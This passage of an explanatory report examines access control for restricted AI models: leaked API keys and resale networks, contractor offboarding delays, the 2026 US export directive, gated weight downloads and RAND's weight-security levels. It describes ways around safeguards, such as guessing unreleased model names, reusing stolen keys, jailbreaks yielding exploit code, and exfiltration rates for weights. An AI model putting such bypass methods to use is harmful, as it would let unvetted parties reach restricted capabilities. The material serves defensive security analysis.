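An unpublished address can't replace that refusal, because developers choose readable names that usually follow a pattern. Suppose a model's name combines a known family name with one of four version formats and one of 90 possible dates. A program that tries one name a second will get through all 360 possibilities in six minutes. A proper secret is random, too long to guess, and replaceable after a leak. A model's name also appears in logs, code and error messages, which people don't protect as carefully as passwords.

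If a server returns "not permitted" for a real model and "not found" for an invented one, it confirms each correct guess of an unreleased model's name. The developer can make the server return the same error in both cases. It can also set an alert for requests that name unreleased models, since few people outside the test have a good reason to send one.

### Stolen API keys

The contractor in the Mythos case apparently took part willingly, whereas the owner of a stolen API key may not know that anyone else is using it.

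An API key is a bearer credential, so the server applies the account's permissions to anyone who presents it, without identifying them. The analyst's passport check and hardware login don't stop a thief from using a key found in a public code project.

Some people profit from other people's credentials by reselling access to AI services. Microsoft sued over one such network, which it calls Storm-2139, in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four alleged developers of the network's tools, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleged that the network collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to enter the customers' AI accounts, and altered what the services would do. According to Microsoft, the network then resold this access with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

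Microsoft divided the participants into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. The users didn't need to steal anything or pass any check, because they used legitimate customers' credentials. A court order let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. The seizure disrupted the sellers, but the legitimate customers still had to replace their exposed keys.

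A more recent allegation concerns a restricted model. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the name "claude-oceanus-v1-p" appeared in Anthropic's Console on 3 June, when outside testers began to report access to it. Within hours, somebody had allegedly resold access through a China-based proxy service for $16 per million input tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. At that price, a 3,000-word prompt (roughly 4,000 tokens) would cost about six cents, plus whatever the seller charged for the answer.

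The story remains unconfirmed. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* (2026) points out that Anthropic had published no model card for Oceanus and had not said on the record that it paused a test because of resale. Buyers also can't easily tell which model is behind a proxy, so the seller could have relabelled an older model. If the report is right, though, an unvetted buyer could get access for pennies to a model that testers had to be vetted to use.

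Developers can make a copied credential useless by tying it to a second secret. In one standard method, DPoP, a program keeps a private key and signs each request with it, and the server accepts the access token only with a matching signature. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it, because the private key was never in the log. Like workload identity federation, DPoP doesn't stop an intruder who controls the program's machine. It also requires every customer to update their software, which helps explain why plain API keys are still common.

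### How long a departing contractor keeps access

The Next Web describes the contractor in the Mythos case as currently employed, so promptly revoking former staff's access would probably not have prevented the incident. But vendors' workers do leave, and a developer often learns of a departure only when the vendor reports it.

Suppose a contractor who evaluates a restricted model for a vendor leaves just after the vendor sends the developer its weekly list of departures. The developer removes people from its directory as soon as it receives the list, and the directory updates the model service every four hours. The service then stops issuing session tokens to the contractor, but the last one issued works until it expires.

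| Stage | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Vendor reports the departure | 168 hours |
| Directory updates the model service | 4 hours |
| Last session token expires | 12 hours |
| Total | 184 hours |

The contractor can therefore use the model for up to 184 hours (seven days and 16 hours) after leaving. Waiting for the vendor's report accounts for 91% of that time. Cutting the token's life from 12 hours to one would reduce the total only to 173 hours, while having the vendor report departures within a day would reduce it to 40. Engineers may prefer to work on the token because they control it, but the developer could shorten this access much more by changing its contract with the vendor.

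API keys can extend this access. If the contractor creates a seven-day key just before the directory update, and closing the account doesn't revoke it, the key's 168 hours replace the token's 12. The total becomes 340 hours, or just over two weeks. If the key never expires, access lasts until someone finds and deletes it.

The table also holds only if the vendor reports the departure. The vendor may forget, especially if the contractor works through another agency and the news has to pass through two companies.

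### Limiting what a borrowed credential can do

Per-model entitlement would address the fault that the Mythos incident seems to have exposed. The developer gives each restricted model its own list or group of approved people, and the endpoint rejects requests from everyone else. A new model's list should start empty. If it inherits the members of an existing "model evaluators" group, everyone who tested the last model can use the new one as soon as it goes online.

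For the vendor's contractor, the rule could be:

> Allow a request for this model if the person is on the model's approved list, the approval has not expired, and the vendor confirmed the assignment within the past 30 days.

The developer has to apply this rule at the endpoint, because a program can still request a model by name when the model is hidden from a menu. The rule also requires a separate identity for each worker.

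Making membership expire limits how long contractors keep access after they leave if nobody remembers to remove them. If an approval lasts 30 days and the vendor must actively renew it, a forgotten contractor keeps access for at most 30 days plus the 16 hours for the directory and the token. But a current worker loses access if a manager is on holiday when the renewal is due. This is usually tolerable for a restricted model, and a reminder a week earlier would prevent most cases.

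Periodic review, in which a manager confirms that each person on a list still needs the model, can find access that is active but unnecessary. Managers who receive 200 names and an "approve all" button are likely to approve everyone without checking, so the developer should show them when each person last used the model and which project the approval was for. With that information, a manager can easily decide to remove a contractor who hasn't used the model in two months.

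Continuous revocation signals shorten the delay between a decision to remove someone's access and the moment that access ends. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines a common format for these signals, and a companion profile covers changes to sessions and credentials.

1. The vendor's identity provider and the model service agree in advance to exchange signals about the vendor's staff.
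2. The vendor closes the contractor's account, and its identity provider sends a signed message that the contractor's sessions are no longer valid.
3. The model service checks the signature and matches the message to the contractor's account.
4. It ends the open sessions, refuses the contractor's remaining tokens and revokes any API keys tied to the account.

A service that accepts tokens without checking them with the issuer needs a list of cancelled tokens and must consult it at every request. Otherwise, a cancelled token will keep working until it expires.

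In the example, signals could remove nearly all of the last 16 hours of the delay but none of the 168 hours before the vendor acts. If the vendor's personnel system also closed accounts automatically on a worker's last day, the whole delay could shrink to minutes.

### Insiders who lend their access

None of these measures stops an approved person from sharing access with a friend. The contractor can log in with a hardware key, then type in other people's prompts or run a small program that forwards them. The checks still pass because every claim about the contractor is true and current, and the requests come from the right machine.

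The risk grows with the number of approved users. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, who thought thousands of people at partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview and that a leak was bound to happen. Suppose 5,000 people have access and each has a one in 2,000 chance of lending it to an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

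> 1 − (1 − 1/2000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92, or about 92%

With 200 people, it is about 10%. Lindner went further and said that if a Discord group had the model, China must already have it. That doesn't follow, since the group had a contractor's help, but a state could also look for a willing insider.

Monitoring gives the developer some chance of catching someone who lends out their credentials. Warning signs include one account in use from two distant places, requests at all hours, and work that doesn't match the person's assignment. Filters for dangerous cybersecurity prompts would have missed the Discord group's use of the model to build websites. Comparing that use with the contractor's assigned evaluations might have caught it, although an evaluator could have a good reason to test how well a model builds a website. A small usage allowance for each person would at least limit how much access an insider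 could pass on before someone asked why the allowance had run out.

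## Nationality, ownership and government lists

In the cases so far, developers chose which claims about users to collect. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two models away from foreign nationals, although Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. Later that month the government also became involved in deciding which companies could use new models first.

### The June 2026 directive

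On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received a letter from US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

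The order took effect at once. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

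The second letter was much easier for Anthropic to apply, because it only had to match accounts to a list of organisations, whereas the first required it to know the nationality of every person making a request. But the exemption covered the listed organisations' "employees", so a foreign contractor at one of them may still have needed a licence.

### The dispute over the reasons

Lutnick didn't explain in the first letter why the restrictions were necessary. Officials later gave several explanations, which don't fully match.

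According to Axios, the administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), a second-hand account on a conservative site, gives a broader reason from an official, who said that Anthropic had declined to pause the release and that the models had to stay restricted for perhaps several weeks while national security agencies strengthened their defences. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

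Commerce lifted the controls soon after Anthropic had dealt with the reported jailbreak. That fits Amazon's concerns better than a worry about the government's own defences, which Anthropic couldn't improve. But the timing would also fit a short pause to strengthen those defences.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

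The company accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if every developer had to recall models over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would halt.

Many outside experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government expressing concern, as Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

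The government also had defenders. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who said that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) says that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

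Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's particular finding added little danger. They are weaker evidence about undiscovered jailbreaks, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way around most of a model's safeguards at once. Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a crude way to limit it, because an American criminal met the government's condition while most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards, did not.

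### The attribute Anthropic lacked

A model provider often knows several things about a user that sound like nationality but can differ from it.

| Fact | How the provider learns it | How it can mislead about nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Location | IP address | Immigrants and travellers are outside their own countries, and a private network can hide where a user is |
| Billing country | Payment card | An employer or relative may pay |
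| Residence | Address, or some identity documents | Many residents are not citizens |
| Employer | Company login or business check | Companies employ foreigners |
| Nationality | Passport | A person may have two nationalities and show only one passport |

An ordinary identity check doesn't necessarily establish a user's nationality. A passport shows it, but a driving licence generally doesn't, because governments also issue licences to foreign residents. If a user passed the check with a driving licence, Anthropic would know her name and face but not whether it could lawfully serve her.

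Company logins rarely show a user's nationality either. The standard OpenID Connect claims include a birth date and a postal address but no nationality. An extension for verified identity data defines a nationality claim, but a bank's login service is unlikely to send it unless someone has configured it to.

The bank probably has the information, since US employers must check that new staff may work in the country. Its personnel department could tell the login service whether each employee counts as a US person for export purposes, and the service could pass a yes or no to Anthropic. This would disclose less than a nationality, and Anthropic could have kept serving at least some business customers. But agreeing on the claim and filling in the records would have taken weeks, and the order applied from the evening it arrived. Anthropic would also have had to rely on each employer's word, and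 could itself have been penalised if an employer was wrong.

There was no comparable source for consumers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. If a million foreign nationals had attempted a new passport check that wrongly passed one in 1,000 of them, it would have let in 1,000 people whom the order barred.

### Deemed exports and foreign persons

The government could apply export rules to people inside the United States because the rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in Seattle counts as an export to Canada.

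Anthropic described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, which in everyday English means citizens of other countries. The rules use the term "foreign person". The *Harvard Law Review* essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this term excludes US citizens and lawful residents (in practice, permanent residents) but includes organisations incorporated outside the US. A French citizen with US permanent residence, for example, is a foreign national but not a foreign person.

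| User | Citizen of another country? | Foreign person under the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa | Yes | Yes |
| French engineer in Texas with US permanent residence | Yes | No |
| US citizen who is also Irish | Yes | No |
| US citizen on a business trip to Toronto | No | No, though sending technology abroad can itself be an export |
| German company with no US incorporation | Not applicable | Yes |

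A provider that checked only passports would wrongly refuse the French engineer. She would also have to show proof of her residence status, a separate document that many identity checks don't ask for. Checking nationality alone might not have been enough for Anthropic in the case of the American in Toronto either, because Lutnick's letter restricted sending the models abroad as well as releasing them to foreigners in the United States.

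Answering a prompt probably does not count as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

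The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a user of Fable never sees the weights, design or source code. Commerce might reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, as the networks of false accounts tried to do. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It finds a much stronger case that a release has occurred when someone works directly with the weights, as some of Anthropic's own staff do.

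The legal grounds for the order were also odd for a worldwide ban. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, yet the ban applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian accountant. Letters informing one company of a new licence requirement are common in the chip trade, but they usually concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

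Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later without conceding the point. At the July hearing, Kessler still listed such controls among the tools the government could use again.

### API integrations and automated agents

A rule based on nationality depends on each request having one human user. Suppose the bank built a tool that reviews new code every night. A developer in Toronto submits the code, the tool sends it to Fable 5 with the bank's API key, and an Indian contractor in North Carolina reads the results. Anthropic sees an American company's key and an American server, although both people involved are foreign.

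The National Law Review (2026) advised companies to check internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sends prompts or code to a controlled model, as well as direct logins. Foreign staff who use the model indirectly could still create a deemed export. Some integrations switch to the newest model automatically, so the bank could have started using Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone there deciding to.

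An agent that runs on a schedule has no nationality, so the bank would have to decide whether to count the nationality of the person who set it up, the person whose request started it, or everyone who can read its output. A deemed export depends on who receives the technology, so the readers' nationalities probably matter most. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, so the nationality of anyone able to prompt the agent might count too.

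The practical solution would be to give a controlled model its own project and key, admit only people whose status the bank has checked, and keep the key out of shared tools. OpenAI's Daybreak projects already work much like this. A small security team could tolerate these restrictions, but they would remove most of the value of a general model that runs inside dozens of office systems.

### Companies owned from unsupported regions

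In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates, because companies in those regions could otherwise get around the restriction by using subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that a government could compel the parent company to share data or help its intelligence services.

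A rule based on ownership excludes different people than one based on nationality would. Under this rule, a Chinese citizen who works for an American bank can use Claude, but an American who works in California for a Chinese company's subsidiary can't use it at work.

The difficulty is finding out who owns a company. Registers often give a company's directors and perhaps its immediate shareholders, but not the owners behind them. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up in the United States. The American register may show only the Singaporean name, and even someone who knows the whole chain can reach two answers:

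> 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36% of the start-up's value

That calculation puts the start-up below the threshold. But the Chinese company can decide what the start-up does, because it controls the holding company that controls the start-up. If the rule is meant to keep out companies that a foreign government can direct, the provider should check for a majority stake at each step and exclude the start-up.

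Other ownership structures are even harder to assess. Three Chinese investors with 20% each hold a majority together, although none does alone. An investment fund may keep its backers confidential. A founder can sell most of the shares and keep control through special voting rights, or run a company through contracts without owning any of it. Shares also change hands, so the answer a customer gave at sign-up may be out of date a year later.

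Large buyers will usually disclose their owners if a contract depends on it, so the rule probably works well against a well-known Chinese company that buys openly through a subsidiary. It gives little protection against an owner that hides, as MiniMax did behind its shell company. For such customers, Anthropic has to rely on evidence from monitoring.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions and held back the general release at the government's request. It first gave access to what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI didn't name the partners, but the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that they were roughly 20 customers and that the administration had approved them.

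"Shared with" implies less government power than "approved". OpenAI's wording is consistent with the company picking its own customers and sending officials the names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have seen the arrangement differently. According to Reuters' report in TechCentral, he did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

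OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and hoped to release the models broadly within weeks. By August GPT-5.6 Sol was its main general model, so the restriction was brief. The preview also suggests that the government's caution was not limited to Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order with penalties.

### The executive order and its trusted partners

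The request to OpenAI drew on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, before the dispute with Anthropic. The order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with three parts.

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
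2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Trump also stated in the order that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence for AI models. In practice, participation may not be entirely voluntary. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

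The government may also have taken a larger role in choosing partners. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a July CNBC report in which two unnamed people said that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models. The White House called participation voluntary. Quartz (2026) adds that, according to one of CNBC's sources, a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would have central authority over which partners get access. The June order does provide for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but gives it no role in approving customers.

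### Who adds and removes members

There have been at least three government-linked lists, and the public knows little about how any of them works.

| | Annex to the 26 June letter | GPT-5.6 preview | Trusted partners under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds members | The commerce secretary | OpenAI, with the government's approval according to the Associated Press | Developers and the government together, or mainly the White House according to CNBC's sources |
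| Who removes them | The commerce secretary, "at any time" | Not disclosed | Not specified in the order |
| Criteria | None published; Anthropic described the members as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure | None published | Two broad aims, but no published test |
| Appeal | None announced | None announced | None in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |

An applicant refused by Anthropic's cyber programme knows which evidence the company wanted and can apply again after seven days, but a bank missing from a government list may not know whether anyone considered it. The bank can't sue to enforce the June order, though it might have another legal claim, such as the one Legion LegalTech brought against the export controls. The developer is also poorly placed to argue the bank's case, because it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

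Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño, who warned that government involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's history makes this a reasonable worry. Earlier in 2026, it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. No published evidence shows that this dispute caused the June directive, but the government can't easily rule that out without publishing its reasons.

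Foreign partners are in a particularly weak position. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, but only to a set of US organisations. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international members.

Two arguments favour keeping some of this secret. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help spies choose targets, and a developer could train a model to score low on a published test. Neither argument applies to the membership criteria or to a process for challenging a refusal, which the government could publish without naming any members.

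Membership of a government list shows only that officials accepted the organisation, so some of the programme's harder cases will need more evidence. For Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews with the US government, the company also asks for evidence about the team and its work.

### The framework since August

Agencies completed the framework around the order's deadline, and the White House briefed companies on 4 August. It showed the details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These parts of the framework would address insiders and borrowed credentials more directly than the partner list does.

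But outsiders couldn't tell which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported complaints from smaller AI developers, who may have to plan a release without knowing whether the threshold applies to them. The government still hadn't released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described partner status as one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America.

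The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the system as de facto licensing and asked whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then the administration had also adopted a lighter approach. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which the president called self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The announced milestones don't include publishing the partner list or any rules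 for joining it.

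## Control of model weights

During the government's 30-day reviews, developers are meant to keep the new model in a high-security environment, because anyone who copies its weights can use the model without an account. Weights can leak from outsiders who received them legitimately or from the developer's own computers.

### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and company laboratories could apply to use the weights for non-commercial research, and Meta considered each application separately. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights.

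*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), treats the leak of Meta's model weights as irreversible. Meta asked some websites to remove copies but could not delete those on people's own computers.

The person who first shared the files may have been an approved researcher who had applied truthfully. Meta could check who applicants were and why they wanted the model, but not whether they would keep it to themselves. Each approval also added a person who could carelessly release the model to everyone.

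A similar leak affected the French developer Mistral in January 2024. Its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had released a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. A watermark may help a developer identify which copy leaked, but it can't undo the leak.

### Gated repositories on Hugging Face

Many developers publish weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. Developers can gate a model so that users must request access before downloading it.

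1. The applicant logs in and agrees to share a username and email address with the author. The author can add questions. In an example from Hugging Face, "company" and "country" are blank text boxes, and the applicant ticks another box to promise non-commercial use.
2. By default, Hugging Face approves the request automatically as soon as the applicant has shared this information. An author who wants to choose the users has to switch to manual approval.
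3. The approved user downloads the weights in a browser or creates an access token, a secret string that lets a program download them.

Applicants state their own company, country and purpose, and under automatic approval those who give false answers still get access. An author who reviews requests by hand can look up the applicant or ask for a message from a university address, but that takes time, and a popular model may attract thousands of requests.

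Hugging Face grants access to gated models only to individual users. If 12 engineers at the bank want to use one, each has to request access. An engineer who leaves the bank may keep her access, because the approval belongs to her account.

A whole department can get around the gate on a model's weights by using the token of one employee who requested access. Hugging Face describes ready-made software packages that use one user's token to download the weights when they start. AMD's *Create a Hugging Face token* warns users not to store tokens as plain text in their code. Cancelling a stolen API key ends the thief's access to the model, but cancelling a stolen token does not remove weights the thief has already downloaded.

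Hugging Face offers organisations single sign-on, audit logs and tools for managing tokens. A bank can use these to supervise its own staff and private models, but they do not help a model's author check whether someone applying for access works at the bank.

According to Hugging Face, authors can withdraw anyone's access at any time, under either kind of approval. This stops further downloads, including downloads of corrected versions of the model, and may disrupt a company whose servers fetch the weights each time they start. It does not affect copies the user has already saved. The author can download a report of who had access to help warn people about a fault or investigate a leak.

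Meta manually approves requests on Hugging Face for at least some of its later Llama models, and also takes applications on its own website. Approval through the website does not always give access to the files on Hugging Face. A researcher called Shao reported this problem in *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, as did another user in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*. A reply to the second user explained that Meta's staff decide these requests, not Hugging Face.

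People without approval to download a gated model may be able to get a copy elsewhere. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user who was tired of waiting for access to Llama learned that others had uploaded copies without a gate. Meta's licence for those versions allows redistribution, so the copies may be legal. The gate therefore gives Meta a record of some users and their agreement to its terms, but little control over who has the model.

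### The AlphaFold 3 application

Google DeepMind kept tighter control of AlphaFold 3. When it released the model's code in November 2024, it required a separate application for the weights. It decided each application at its sole discretion and aimed to reply within two or three working days.

Only people at non-commercial organisations, such as universities and research institutes, could use the weights. They had to get the weights directly from Google and could share them only within their organisation. They also couldn't use the model's predictions to train a similar model. Other scientists could use a hosted version, which limited the number of predictions each day.

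Unlike Hugging Face's gate, this process ties permission to the user's organisation. It also resembles a data access committee more than a tick box, because a person can refuse a request. But the restrictions seem designed more to protect a business than to prevent misuse, since Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to design drugs. A university virologist who intended harm would meet the published conditions.

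The control also quickly lost much of its value. Later that November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 with open weights and permission for commercial use. They described it as about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. A developer that restricts access to its own weights can't stop others from training an equivalent model.

### Why group membership is too weak inside a developer

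A developer that never releases its weights still has to let some staff work with them. The simplest way to control their access is a "model weights" group in the staff directory. This may be enough to control access to an endpoint, but a member with direct access to the weights could copy the entire model in a single session, and removing that person from the group afterwards would not recover the copy.

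Suppose 50 employees are able to copy the weights, and each has a 1% chance in a given year of turning dishonest or losing control of their account. If these events are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one dishonest employee or compromised account could be used to copy the weights that year. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring two people for each copy.

| Rule for copying the weights | Chance that dishonest or hijacked accounts can satisfy it |
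|---|---|
| Any one of 50 members | 39% |
| Any two of 50 members | 9% |
| One of 45 engineers and one of five separate approvers | 1.8% |

The last row adds separation of duties, so nobody can both request an action and approve it. The risk falls because the attacker now needs someone from a very small group. The real reduction is probably smaller, because an intruder who controls one account will use it to go after the second, and busy approvers may approve anything a colleague requests.

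RAND recommends approval by several people for every intentional copy of the full weights, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The approval covers a fixed number of copies. A suitable rule might be:

> The weights may be copied to the new data centre if an engineer with current access requests it and the head of security and a second reviewer, neither of whom made the request, approve this particular copy.

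At least two people should approve each change to the software that guards the weights. RAND warns that a "force submit" button or direct access to the files would let people bypass this rule. People who use the weights should also not be able to edit the logs.

RAND also advises that access expire unless someone renews it. It suggests limits of 20 people who can copy the weights, 50 who have direct access on an isolated network, and 100 who can run their own code under a limit on output. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

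### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five levels of protection. Each is a rough benchmark and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, restricted access and a log of who used them |
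| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage only on servers, and hardware security keys for staff |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted interfaces and approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outbound data, and processors that protect the weights during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use, and supervised access for everyone |

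The gap between SL2 and SL3 matters most for access control, because SL2 does not aim to stop insiders. A developer could have good passwords, hardware keys and prompt software updates and still not prevent one unhappy engineer from stealing the weights.

RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, starting with two at SL3 and rising to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

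The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but much less about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements, unsupported by any record of successful defence.

### Interfaces and limits on outbound data

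Most staff who work with a model don't need to read its weights. RAND describes three kinds of restricted interface for SL3.

- A narrow service can accept text and return only the model's answer. Researchers who train the model can get a few more functions. The security team has to check each function carefully, because one that returns a single chosen weight would let a patient thief collect them all.
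- A researcher can run any code on a secure server that limits how much data comes out.
- A researcher can work freely on an isolated network in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

Limits on the rate of outbound data work because model weights are so large. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits per second. At a thousandth of that speed, it would take more than nine days, which would give the security team time to notice the transfer.

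A limit on copying model weights has to apply to all users combined. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher and a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model through one account would take 83 years, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could copy 600 gigabytes, or 60% of the model, in a year. That far exceeds the total of 1% a year that RAND gives as an example in the same passage.

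A thief also may not need the whole file. Compressing a model from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks it to a quarter of its size, and it often still works well. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, a thief using the 50 accounts could take the useful part in two months.

Strict limits on outgoing data are much harder to combine with a public service. For SL4, RAND suggests capping all data leaving a protected set-up at, for example, 5% of the weights' size each year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, the set-up could send around 400 tokens a second, enough for only a handful of people chatting at once. A developer could run many set-ups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.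 The example helps explain why some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and later claims

Anthropic put several of these ideas into practice in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including requirements that two people approve access to weights and that staff computers run only approved programs. It also introduced what it called preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights.

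Despite their similar names, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 treat insiders differently. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 weight protections against non-state attackers. In a policy revision that month, it also excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can get access to systems that process the weights. SL3 explicitly covers insiders. Two-person approval makes theft by an employee harder, but Anthropic did not promise to stop a determined employee.

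In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If so, some other developers would have failed even SL2.

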